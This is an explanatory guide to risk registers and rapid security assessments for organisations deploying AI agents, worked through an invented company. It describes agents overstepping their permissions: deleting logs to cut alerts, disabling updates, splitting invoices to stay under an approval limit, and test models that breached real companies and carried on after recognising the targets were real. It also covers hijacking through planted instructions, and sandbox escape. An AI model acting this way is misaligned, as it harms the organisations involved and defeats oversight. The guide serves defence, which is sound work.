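# Risk registers and rapid security assessments for organisations that deploy autonomous AI systems

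## What risk registers and posture assessments do, and what agents change

A risk register is an organisation's record of the risks it has identified. For each risk, it lists the estimated likelihood and severity of the harm, the chosen response, the person accountable for it, and the progress made. A posture assessment is a dated judgement of how well the current controls would prevent, detect, contain and reverse harm. The word "posture" comes from ordinary computer security. The *security posture* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers both the people, equipment and policies an organisation has for its defence and its ability to react when the situation changes.

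Neither risk registers nor posture assessments were made for AI agents. From here on, "agent" means an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools and credentials without a person approving each step. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes agents as usually consisting of at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding" software that connects the model to its tools. A deployer is an organisation that runs agents in its own work, whether or not it built the model. Deployers need a new kind of risk register entry, because an agent can cause harm itself, and other people can use it to cause harm.

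### How the two tools fit together

An assessment starts to go out of date as soon as it ends because people keep changing permissions, whereas a register stays current because people keep updating it. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a NIST guide, call assessment reports and registers complementary. The report records in detail what the assessors examined and assumed, and the register provides the summary leaders use to make decisions.

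Risk registers and assessments inform each other. If an assessor finds that nobody has restored a backup in a year, the impact figure is doubtful for every register entry that counts on backups to keep a loss small, and the entry's owner has to correct the figure or arrange a restore test. Without assessments, a register fills up with estimates about controls that nobody has tried. The register in turn helps the next assessor decide what to test first, because leaders' decisions to accept risks usually depend on a few controls. It also gives findings an owner, which they otherwise tend to lack. Quinn and colleagues say that an organisation building its first register should fix obvious problems straight away and not wait for the paperwork.

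### The vocabulary, on a lost computer

Quinn and colleagues adopt the US government definition of risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". That is too broad to quantify, so a register lists risk scenarios. Each scenario describes a source of harm, the conditions that let it happen, the resources affected and the result, in enough detail for someone to estimate the risk. Quinn and colleagues give "I'm worried about floods" as an example of an inadequate entry. An adequate one describes a hurricane whose storm surge floods the data centre, damages critical file servers and costs revenue through lost business. "The AI might go rogue" is inadequate because, like the flood entry, it is too vague to estimate.

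Their sample register, for an imaginary organisation, has a more everyday case: somebody leaves a portable workstation full of digital designs in a taxi. They put the likelihood at 0.8 and the impact at 0.7, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Exposure is likelihood combined with impact, usually by multiplication, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and they rate this as moderate. Another entry, a PC stolen from the reception area, has almost the same likelihood, 0.75, but an impact of only 0.1, so its exposure is 0.075. The organisation accepts the risk of the reception theft and spends nothing on it, but it spends $275,000 on the workstation risk, for measures that include disk encryption and remote tracking. Both entries involve a missing computer, and nearly all of the difference in exposure comes from what the computer gives access to.

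Residual risk is the risk left after the chosen response is in place. Encrypting a computer doesn't change the likelihood that someone will leave it in a taxi, but it prevents the finder from reading the designs. The impact therefore falls to roughly the price of the machine and a few days' work.

Leaders decide how much residual risk to accept. Risk appetite is the broad amount of risk they will take, and risk tolerance is the measurable limit that puts the appetite into practice. Quinn and colleagues use email as an example, where the appetite is for a service that runs for the large majority of the day and the tolerance is no interruption longer than five minutes in core hours. For the workstations, the appetite might be that the firm can accept losing hardware but not designs, and the tolerance that no unencrypted machine leaves the building. A key risk indicator is a measurement that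 warns when a risk is nearing or past its tolerance, which here could be a weekly count of machines with encryption switched off.

### What an agent changes

Unlike a lost workstation, which does nothing until somebody finds it, an agent already has work to do and permission to do it. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) approach this from personnel security, the vetting and monitoring of trusted staff. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and observe that the definition still works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) likewise treat the AI system as an untrusted insider when they plan for a model whose training has gone wrong. Defences that keep strangers out do little here, because the agent has logged in legitimately.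 The harm it can do is limited by its reach, which is everything it can read, change, spend or start with its permissions, including through other agents.

It is easy to underestimate how much an agent can access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only at launch, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted identity. Permissions also tend to accumulate. Martin and Mercer suggest that an agent might gain more of them much as an employee does, by persuading a manager that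 it needs them to do its job.

Agent processes can also outpace human monitoring, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn. In the case described in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), no reviewer could have stepped in. An assessor therefore has to separate controls that block an action from controls that report it afterwards. An alert about a wrong payment, for example, is useful mainly if the bank can still recall the money.

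Model updates have no good parallel among human staff. A vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight while the agent keeps its name, credentials and place in the workflow. *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs of each task. Accuracy rose steadily across the models, but reliability improved only marginally, and a newer model was not always more reliable than the one before it. The models came out between early 2024 and late 2025, so the scores are already old, but the consequence for a register does not depend on them. An estimate of likelihood applies to the model version it was measured on, so it needs review after an update. Martin and Mercer have a similar worry about upgrades that get less scrutiny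 than the original system did.

The last change is that agents can be copies of one another. Ten agents running on one model have roughly the same habits, unlike ten clerks in a finance department, so wording in an invoice that misleads one agent may well mislead the others. They will not always act identically, though. Rabanser and colleagues found that the same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, frequently produced different outcomes. One clean test run therefore proves little, because a weakness that appears only sometimes can still be present in every copy. Shared weaknesses also undermine the common practice of having a second agent check the first, because two agents on the same model are not independent. Rabanser and colleagues add that when agents use each other's output, a single bad result can become an accepted premise for all the agents downstream.

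### Four causes of the same act

Suppose an agent that installs software updates has deleted the firewall logs. At first the security team knows only that the action was unsanctioned, meaning outside the scope the agent was authorised to work in, whatever the cause. The deletion could have happened in at least four ways.

The agent may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal, or uses means, that its developer or deployer did not intend. For example, it may have been told to keep the number of open security alerts low, and an empty log produces no alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case, in which an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates because they cause reboots. AI sabotage is action by a misaligned agent that damages or undermines its organisation's systems, work or decisions. The term covers mundane cases like these as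 well as deliberate subversion.

Or an outsider may have steered it, which makes it a compromised agent. The common method is what NIST calls agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in data that the agent is likely to read, and the agent carries them out. For the update agent, a software package's release notes would be a natural place to hide them. The attacker may also have built a backdoor into the model long before.

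The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example of insider misuse in which an agent deletes firewall logs. A staff member outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch on every machine and clean up the logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow the deletion.

Finally, the agent may simply have mistaken the log directory for temporary files. Rabanser and colleagues argue that such errors should count as a security threat in their own right, since an agent can do harm without being misaligned. They describe an airline's customer service agent that, in five identical attempts, approves a refund in three and refuses it in two. Nobody attacked the agent and it has no unintended goal, but the airline is no longer enforcing its own policy.

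Other schemes divide the risks differently. NIST puts planted backdoors in one category and all harmful behaviour by uncompromised models in another, which groups misalignment with error. Shah and colleagues sort by who, if anyone, has bad intent, and add a category for harms that arise between several people or systems when no single one is at fault. They warn that their categories overlap and leave gaps, as do the four causes here. For example, an agent's error can often do damage only because someone granted permissions carelessly. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the founder of PocketOS attributed the nine-second deletion more to the surrounding systems than to the model.

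Martin and Mercer list characteristics of insiders that can also guide an investigation. To check for external influence, an investigator can ask what the agent read just before it acted and who wrote it. For timing, the investigator can ask whether the behaviour started with a model update or after someone edited the agent's instructions. Intentionality is the hardest to assess. Martin and Mercer caution that output that looks like calculated deceit may result only from an ambiguous prompt or patterns in the training data, and investigators may never determine whether an agent was misaligned or merely wrong.

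Sorting risks by cause matters a great deal for estimating likelihood, but less for estimating impact. The agent's reach limits the harm under all four causes, so a deployer that removes the agent's right to delete logs has dealt with that risk whatever the cause. To estimate how likely errors are, a deployer can count them in its own records, since they occur more or less anywhere. An attacker chooses the moment and the target, and a misaligned agent may act where nobody is looking, so a year without recorded incidents is much weaker evidence that either is unlikely. Martin and Mercer say organisations underestimate human insiders because they take an absence of evidence for evidence of absence.

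### An invented company

The worked numbers in later sections belong to Oakmere Software, an invented firm of 400 people with three agents.

| Agent | Work in a year | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 40,000 tasks | Writes to the repositories that hold the company's code; can start a production deployment, which puts new code into live use |
| Payments agent | 12,000 invoices | Pays up to $10,000 on an invoice without approval |
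| Support agent, which a vendor hosts | 150,000 conversations | Reads customer records |

These descriptions need care. The $10,000 limit, for example, applies to each invoice and does not cap the daily total. The payments agent handles 48 invoices a day over 250 working days, so up to $480,000 could leave the company in a day without anyone's approval. The actual total would usually be much lower, because most invoices would be far below the limit. Checking every coding task for ten minutes would take about 6,700 hours a year, or nearly four full-time people, so in practice staff will check only a sample. If the coding agent can write to the repository that holds the payment limit, it can affect payments too. The support agent takes in text from strangers all day, and the vendor may decide when the agent's model changes.

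The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Oakmere uses all three of its agents for tasks that are higher-risk or sensitive.

Oakmere's security lead would first spend a few days assessing the current position, then choose which sabotage and misalignment scenarios to record. The lead would next write the entries, estimate likelihood and loss, and set responses, owners and limits. The results would go into the security and AI management standards that Oakmere already follows, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against running AI security as a separate discipline. Somebody then has to keep the register current and have it checked.

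## Assessing the current security position in days

In a week, a security lead can find the organisation's agents, map what they can access, review the evidence for the controls around them and test a few of those controls, but can't audit every agent. A five-day assessment can borrow from the much quicker methods that some organisations publish.

### What the existing quick methods miss

*How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), from the security training organisation SANS Institute, is a questionnaire that takes about ten minutes. Its 15 questions, each scored from 0 to 5, are split equally between protecting AI systems, using AI for security work and governing AI. Several questions suit agents well, such as whether each agent has its own credentials and a documented human owner, and whether the organisation can trace a harmful action back to the person who authorised it.

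The most useful rule limits a team to a score of 2 if it can describe a control but can't point to a document, policy or metric. For example, a team might rate its agent credentials at 4 because the keys change automatically, but the score drops to 2 if nobody can produce a schedule or a log of a key changing. Without this rule, people tend to score the control they meant to build. The overall result also can't be more than one stage above the weakest of the three groups, so scores of 5, 5 and 1 give at most 2. A separate cap ties the result to the governance group in the same way, but as worded it adds almost nothing, because governance can never score below the weakest group.

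The SANS Institute's questions don't cover whether anyone can stop an agent, or what would limit the damage if nobody did. On the questions about using AI, a security team gets the top score for automated response only if it authorises agents to fix basic problems themselves. That may improve its defences, but it also extends what the agents can do. Because the result describes the whole organisation, it can fail to show one badly contained agent among twenty well-contained ones.

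Mozilla's *Rapid Risk Assessment* takes about 30 minutes and counts as a failure if it runs over 60. An analyst meets the owner of a service, lists the data the service can touch, and asks what would happen if all of it leaked, became wrong or disappeared. They rate the worst case by its consequences. For example, mainstream news coverage and a problem that occupies a small team for more than a week both count as maximum impact. The analyst cuts off long discussions of controls and spends little time on likelihood, because both can use up the meeting.

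That works well for a database, but questions about data miss much of the harm an agent can do. If Oakmere's payments agent pays a convincing fake invoice, no data has leaked or been lost, and the service is running normally. The analyst also needs to ask what is the worst the agent could do with its permissions before somebody stopped it. Mozilla also assesses one service at a time and suggests splitting up large ones, but an agent may work across several services, and the harm may come from the combination.

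NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) sets out security outcomes for governance, identification, protection, detection, response and recovery. An organisation writes a current profile of the outcomes it achieves and a target profile of those it wants, then plans work to close the gap. Because the outcomes apply to any kind of technology, an organisation could describe its security quite thoroughly without asking which of its agents can instruct which others, although NIST's Cyber AI Profile adds detail on AI.

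Oakmere's security lead combines Mozilla's half hour on the worst case, SANS's rule about evidence, and NIST's separate columns for the current and target positions.

### Five days and the people they need

| Day | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search company records and ask staff about agents | An inventory with an owner for each agent |
| 2 | Map reach, credentials and delegation; spend half an hour on each agent's worst case | A reach map, with the most dangerous agents first |
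| 3 | Put questions in six areas to the owners and collect documents | A file of evidence, with the gaps marked |
| 4 | Run live checks | Measured times, passes and failures |
| 5 | Score the agents, assign the findings and report | A two-page report |

This schedule suits a company with a handful of agents. A company with hundreds should do the first day's work for all of them and the remaining work only for the few with the greatest reach.

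Each agent's owner has to attend. If nobody is sure who that is, Mozilla suggests choosing whoever would decide to turn the service off in an incident. Owners often don't know the technical details, so the lead also needs an engineer who can open the agent's settings and the administrator who issues and revokes credentials. That makes four people including the lead, and Mozilla advises against more than four or five.

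The assessment needs a few other people only briefly. Someone from purchasing can help for an hour on the first day. Vendors should also get their questions that day, since few will answer in an afternoon. An executive with the authority to accept a risk or switch an agent off should attend the meeting on the last day, or decisions on the findings will have to wait for another meeting.

The lead should leave likelihood estimates, code review, vendor audits and red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, for a full assessment. Red-teaming can involve a lot of work. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, published records of 10,796 complete runs from their tests of a single research assistant. Their paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, argues that checking the parts of an agent separately isn't enough, because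 a small weakness in one part can lead to serious harm through another. For example, reading untrusted text from a web page is much more dangerous if the agent can also transfer money.

Judgements about how the model tends to behave should also wait. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current tests of agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. The quick assessment therefore concentrates on the systems around the agent, where a lead can find out in an afternoon, for example, whether a server refuses a revoked key.

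### Finding the agents

The inventory should include agents the company built, agents inside software it bought, and agents staff set up themselves. The last two are the easiest to miss, because a vendor may add an agent to a product the company has used for years, and an employee can connect one to a work mailbox in a few minutes.

An August 2026 notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites a news report that a personal AI assistant reserved gym classes for its user further ahead than the booking system permitted. The assistant also reportedly removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. An employee's agent could take similar actions in a supplier's or customer's system, using an account in the employer's name. The inventory therefore needs to cover agents that act in other organisations' systems.

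Company records give the lead several places to look:

- the identity system, for service accounts, access keys and outside applications that staff have connected to their accounts
- invoices and expense claims, for AI subscriptions
- network logs, for traffic to AI providers
- scheduled jobs and code repositories, for scripts that call a model
- contracts and release notes, for new features in existing software.

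An agent that someone pays for personally and runs on their own laptop may leave no trace in any of these, so the lead has to ask staff, and should promise beforehand that nobody will get into trouble for answering. For bought software, the lead should ask the vendor which actions the software can take without a person approving them, and whether those features are on by default, because "Does your product use AI?" is too vague.

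A larger company can estimate how many agents its search has missed with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the company finds 30 agents in identity records and 20 in spending records, and 15 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40. The two lists together contain 35 different agents, so the search has probably missed about five. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to be on the other. Officially approved agents tend to be on both, so the number missed is probably higher.

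Oakmere's search confirms its three agents. It also finds a meeting tool, which isn't an agent because it only writes summaries. The lead notes the tool separately anyway, because an update could let it send emails.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend periodically comparing the register of agents with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't registered. A company shouldn't start refusing access during the first assessment, because that could stop useful work that nobody had listed. Once the inventory is reasonably complete, refusing access is a good way to find the remaining agents, because people complain when their agents stop working.

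### Mapping what each agent can reach

For each agent, the lead records what it can read, change, spend and start, and which credential lets it do so. The permissions should come from the live system, since design documents describe what somebody intended at launch. The record also needs the people and systems that can put text in front of the agent. Oakmere's record for its coding agent looks like this:

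| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of engineering |
| Model | Vendor, version and date of last change |
| Credential | One access token, 14 months old, with no expiry date |
| Reads | All repositories; bug reports, including text from customers |
| Changes | All repositories |
| Spends | Nothing directly, but deployments can raise cloud bills |
| Starts | Production deployments |
| Agents it can affect | Payments agent, through the file that holds the payment limit |

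The last field takes the most thought. The lead can draw each agent as a point, with an arrow from agent A to agent B if A can give B a task, change B's settings or supply information that B acts on. A's reach is everything it can do directly, plus everything that can be done by every agent that can be reached by following the arrows from A. This usually overstates the danger, because B may refuse a bad instruction or a control may catch it, but that is acceptable in a first map. The lead can then check what would stop a bad instruction at each arrow.

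At Oakmere, one arrow runs from the coding agent to the payments agent, because the coding agent can edit the settings file that holds the $10,000 payment limit. If it changed the limit to $100,000, by mistake or otherwise, the most that could be paid out in a day without approval would rise from $480,000 to $4.8 million. That afternoon, the lead moves the file somewhere the coding agent can't write to.

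Another route runs through support staff, who paste customers' messages into bug reports that the coding agent reads. Text from a stranger can therefore reach an agent that can start a production deployment, although no software connects the two. A diagram of system connections wouldn't show this route. The lead finds it by asking the engineer where the bug reports come from.

Shared credentials also belong on the map. If two agents use the same key, the logs can't show which of them acted, and revoking the key stops both.

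The lead and each owner spend half an hour using the map to work out the worst case for each agent. For the support agent, this is the disclosure of every customer record it can read. For the payments agent, it is a day of maximum payments to the wrong people. The lead starts the detailed work with the coding agent, which has the most serious worst case. Faulty code in production could disrupt the whole business and expose data that the agent has no permission to read.

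### Questions in six areas

The questions for day three come from *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and covers both attacks on agents built on large language models and harm from those agents' own behaviour.

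The guidance contains more than a hundred recommended practices but doesn't rank them or provide a way to score them. Many are for companies that design and build agents, so a deployer can use those mainly as questions for vendors. An appendix lists what should be in place before deploying an agent, including strong authentication, a sandboxed environment, access limited to exact resources and times, credentials that expire when a job ends, checks on outside components, and incident plans that teams regularly test. Oakmere deployed its agents before putting these measures in place, so they are now overdue.

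The practices that matter most to a deployer fall into six areas.

| Area | Questions | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Does one register list every live agent and its owner? When did someone last compare it with the live systems? | The register; a list of active accounts from the identity system |
| Identity and permissions | Does each agent have its own credential? When does it expire? Does the system check permission at every request? Can the agent change its own permissions? | An export of current permissions; credential expiry dates |
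| Logging and monitoring | Do the logs record tool use, information retrieved, permission changes and messages between agents? Can the agent alter the logs? Who receives alerts? | Log entries for a real task; a recent alert and the response to it |
| Containment | What can the agent connect to? What limits its speed and volume? Can staff return it to an earlier version? | Network rules; usage limits; a record of a successful return to an earlier version |
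| Human approval and authority to stop | Which actions need approval first? Who wrote that list? Who can stop the agent at night? | The approval settings; a duty rota with named people |
| Incident response | Does the plan cover an agent that does harm? When did the team last practise it? Who answers for the loss? | The plan; notes from the last exercise |

Some of these questions are easy to answer wrongly. For example, an engineer may say that the system checks the agent's permissions, even though it checks them only once, when the agent starts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision like this. An agent that has already passed the check may also keep working after an administrator revokes its access.

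An organisation may also have logs that nobody can use. The agencies acknowledge that agent logs can be enormous, repetitive and loosely structured. They recommend running agents in environments that prevent them from writing to the logs, and requiring a person's approval before any logs are deleted. An assessor should ask to see the log entries for one real task, because a dashboard screenshot is weak evidence.

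The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. If the agent decides whether an action is risky enough to ask about, the control depends on the same judgement it is meant to check. An owner may describe an instruction such as "ask before doing anything dangerous" as an approval control, but the deployment system will accept a command whether or not the agent asked first.

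For incident response, the agencies recommend procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from an agent's compromise. An assessor should also ask about misaligned agents, because the recovery is different. After an attack, the team can remove the malicious text, replace the credentials and restart the agent. A misaligned agent may repeat the behaviour after a restart, because the cause is in the agent itself. The plan therefore has to name someone who can keep the agent switched off and find another way to do its work.

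One prerequisite in the appendix is that organisations use only components the owner fully understands, including the processes they may trigger. Nobody fully understands a large language model, so a strict assessor would fail every agent. A more practical test is whether the owner can say what the component connects to, what it can start, and what the company would lose if it misbehaved.

Oakmere can't inspect most of the vendor-hosted support agent's controls itself, so the lead asks the vendor for documents and a demonstration of the stop procedure. Until the vendor provides these, the lead treats its assurances like any other undocumented claim.

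### Live checks

Documents describe how controls are meant to work, so on the fourth day the lead tests some of the controls. Each check needs the owner's written agreement, a time when few people are using the system, and a way to restore normal service. Checks on vendor-hosted agents also need the vendor's permission. If a check on the live system could harm customers, the lead can use a test copy, but should record any differences between the copy and the live system.

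Oakmere's lead first tests how quickly revoking the coding agent's credential cuts off its access. The agent runs a harmless task that reads a test file every minute. The administrator then revokes the credential, and the lead times how long the reads continue. They should stop almost immediately, but they go on for 40 minutes because one system saved its earlier approval of the credential. The coding agent handles 40,000 tasks a year, or about 20 an hour over 250 eight-hour days. In a real incident, it could start about 13 more tasks after the security team thought it had cut off access.

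The next step is to stop the agent altogether. The person on duty should do this from their own account, using the written instructions. The engineer who built the agent should not help, because they may be asleep during a real incident. The lead times the stop from the person's decision to the agent's last action. The agent's queued jobs, scheduled tasks and any helper agents it has started must stop too. At Oakmere, the stop takes four minutes.

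The cost of a delay depends on the pace of the work. If the payments agent spreads its 48 invoices evenly over eight hours, it pays six an hour. A 20-minute delay would let through about two more invoices, worth at most $20,000. If the agent pays everything in one batch each morning, it may have paid out the whole day's money before anyone reaches the controls. The lead should find out which schedule the agent follows before deciding that 20 minutes is fast enough.

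To test the logs, the lead picks a production change from the previous month and asks the team to trace it to its origin. The lead has to choose the change because the team would naturally pick one it knows it can explain. The trace should show who asked for the work, what the agent read, which tools and credential it used, which model version was running and who approved the result. Oakmere's team finds all of this in 25 minutes except the model version, which the logs don't record. Without it, nobody could tell whether a change in the agent's behaviour followed an update.

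The last check is on the sandbox, a closed environment where the coding agent tries out new code. The lead runs a small program there, under the agent's account, that requests a harmless page from a server Oakmere owns. The request should fail, and the network log should record the attempt. The lead should also test access to the internal network and to any service the sandbox uses to download software, since people often forget that such a service connects to the outside. At Oakmere the page loads. The engineers had called the environment a sandbox for a year without running this test.

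A failed check is strong evidence because it has found an actual weakness, but a pass covers only the route the lead tested, as it was on that day.

### Sandboxes with a way out

Oakmere's mistake is invented, but in 2026 some of the largest AI companies found the same fault in outside test environments for their models.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the most detailed account. The company was testing how well its Claude models could attack computer systems, using fictional targets in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it was connected to the internet and neither company knew. In six test runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three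 real organisations. In one of the incidents, a model also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available.

Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reported for CNN that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving Meta's Muse Spark model internet access. Irregular said that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed, and that the model hadn't broken out of a sandbox.

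Google's tests with Irregular in May 2026 also went wrong. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that a system meant to be isolated was still connected, and that Google's Gemini model entered the networks of three companies. The fictional target had the same name as a real company. Google first chose not to publicise the incidents, on the grounds that there had been no damage, and confirmed them only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* adds that Google didn't regard the behaviour as misalignment.

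These cases are weak evidence of how often an ordinary business agent, such as a coding agent fixing a bug, would attack another company. The models had instructions to break into a target, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that it normally uses for released models. Any organisation could make the same configuration mistake, though. An open route is also a risk with agents that never attack anything, because confidential data can leave through it and malicious instructions can come in.

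The incidents also show that a documented control may not exist. Anthropic's instructions to the model stated that there was no internet access, so an assessor who accepted documents as proof would have given containment a good score. SANS's rule limits the score for claims that aren't documented, and these incidents are a good reason to also limit the score for documented controls that haven't been tested.

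Reading a sample of logs probably wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the unauthorised access in six of them. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Trying to load a web page from inside the environment before the tests began would have revealed the open connection.

The companies also couldn't rely on the victims to tell them. The two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but it didn't find them until 24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure of a separate incident prompted it to look. Google heard about its own incidents from Irregular in late July, about two months after they happened.

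It would also be unwise to rely on the agent to notice that something is wrong. The three Claude models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. The oldest identified the systems as real and carried on. Another considered the possibility but returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who concludes that a model's judgement isn't a containment control. He recommends blocking all outgoing connections by default and logging every attempt. He works for a vendor, but following this advice doesn't require buying its products.

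The fault spread because the companies used the same supplier. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular ran the environments in the Anthropic and Meta cases, and in a separate incident with OpenAI models. Customers of the same agent vendor can also share a misconfiguration, and each may assume that another has checked for it. A deployer should run its own test of the connection where the contract allows it, and otherwise ask the vendor for the dated result of its test.

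The sandbox check is also limited, because it finds connections that somebody left open but doesn't show whether a capable agent could force its way through a closed one. That takes specialist testing, which belongs in the full assessment. In the incident that led Anthropic to start its review, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. ComplexDiscovery warns against confusing such an escape with an agent acting outside its permitted scope.

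### Scoring and reporting

On the last day the lead scores each agent in the six areas. Oakmere uses an illustrative scale from 0 to 3, which doesn't come from any standard:

- 0 means that there is no control.
- 1 means that the control is partial, has no documents behind it or has failed a live check.
- 2 means that the control is documented and in use, but has a known gap or hasn't had a test.
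- 3 means that the control is documented, in use and confirmed by a live check or a comparison with live records.

The coding agent's results are mixed.

| Area | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 3 | The record is complete and matches the live systems |
| Identity and permissions | 1 | The token never expires, covers every repository and worked for 40 minutes after revocation |
| Logging and monitoring | 2 | The trace succeeded, but the logs leave out the model version |
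| Containment | 1 | The sandbox could reach the internet |
| Human approval and authority to stop | 2 | The stop took four minutes, but deployments don't need approval |
| Incident response | 1 | The general plan doesn't mention agents, and nobody has practised for one |

The scores add up to 10, so the mean is 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 and the minimum is 1. An agent that scored 3, 3, 3, 0, 1 and 0 would have the same mean, but no containment and no incident plan. An executive who saw only the mean, which is a little over halfway up the scale, might think that either agent was in reasonable shape.

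The mean is also a poor guide to what to fix. It rises to 11 ÷ 6 = 1.83 whether Oakmere improves its logs from 2 to 3 or closes the sandbox and raises containment from 1 to 2. This makes the two jobs look equally valuable, although one adds a missing detail to the logs and the other closes an open connection to the internet. Averaging also treats every step on the scale as the same size, which the definitions don't support.

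The weakest area should set the priority because one control can't replace another. If the coding agent starts to deploy faulty code, the excellent inventory lets the security team find the owner's name within a minute, but the agent's token still works for 40 minutes after it is revoked. Attackers make this worse because they look for the weakest point. A misaligned agent may also find it if the missing control leaves a shortcut to the agent's goal. Accidental errors aren't targeted at the weakest area, so the other controls help more against them. But when an error does occur in the weak area, that area largely determines the size of the loss.

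The minimum, however, doesn't distinguish an agent that scores 1 in every area from one that scores 1 in a single area. It also doesn't reflect what the agent can do. A score of 1 for containment hardly matters for an agent that can only book meeting rooms, but matters a great deal for one that can deploy code. The lead should therefore show all six scores for each agent, start with the agents that have the greatest reach, and work on their weakest areas first.

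Oakmere's coding agent has three areas tied at 1. The lead puts identity and permissions first, because a narrower token would limit the damage whatever the cause. The sandbox connection is quick to close, so the engineers close it the same day and repeat the check. Containment stays at 1 in the report, with a note about the repair, because the score describes what the assessment found. Incident response needs a plan and an exercise, and the head of engineering agrees to a date for both.

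The report should fit on two pages. It gives the date, the agents covered, the model version behind each one and the six scores, each with a target. Every finding has an owner and a deadline. The report also lists what nobody checked. At Oakmere, that includes most of the support agent's controls, because the vendor's documents haven't arrived.

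## Which sabotage and misalignment scenarios to record

Oakmere's assessment mapped what each agent can reach and listed weak controls, but it didn't list the risks. "The coding agent's token never expires" describes a weak control, and someone still has to work out what harm could follow from it. The three agents can do so many things that the list of conceivable harms is very long, and most aren't worth analysing. The security lead needs about ten scenarios that are specific enough to estimate.

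### A rule for turning a worry into a risk

In the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, each risk in the register must start from an element of the system, happen through a failure mode and end in a hazard. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), who work at Singapore's government technology agency and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, set out this rule in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*.

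An element can be a component of a single agent (its model, tools, instructions or memory). It can also be part of the wider design, such as how agents connect to one another, what permissions they have and how staff monitor them. The third kind of element is a capability, which is something the agent can do by itself, such as running code or giving tasks to other agents. There are three failure modes. In agent failure, the agent performs badly, is unreliable or is misaligned. In external manipulation, somebody tricks it. In tool or resource malfunction, something the agent depends on breaks or is inadequate. The hazards fall into nine categories, including data breaches, disrupted services, fraud and the spread of wrong information.

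Capabilities are the most useful starting point for a deployer. Khoo and colleagues point out that many different tools do the same job and one tool can allow many kinds of action, so a register organised by tool would be long and soon out of date. People without technical training can also discuss what might happen when an agent makes payments, but they would struggle with a list of software interfaces.

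Oakmere's payments agent has the capability the framework calls Business Transactions, which covers making payments within authorised limits. The lead combines this capability with each failure mode in turn.

| Failure mode | What could happen | Nearest hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Agent failure | The agent divides a $28,000 invoice into three so that each part is under the $10,000 limit | Application: unintended use of software |
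| External manipulation | Text hidden in an invoice gives new bank details, and the agent pays a criminal | Illegal activities: fraud |
| Tool or resource malfunction | The supplier database returns old bank details, and the agent pays the wrong account | Misrepresentation: wrong information that nobody corrects |

None of the nine categories is purely financial loss, which would concern Oakmere most here. Khoo and colleagues describe the categories as an aid to finding risks, not a strict classification, so Oakmere can add its own.

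The table's rows satisfy the ARC rule, but they aren't risk scenarios yet because they leave out the conditions and most of the result. For the first row, the lead writes: "The payments agent has instructions to clear the queue every day. A $28,000 invoice arrives while the approver is on holiday. The agent enters it as three smaller invoices and pays them all. Nobody has checked the invoice, and if it is false, the bank may be unable to recover the money."

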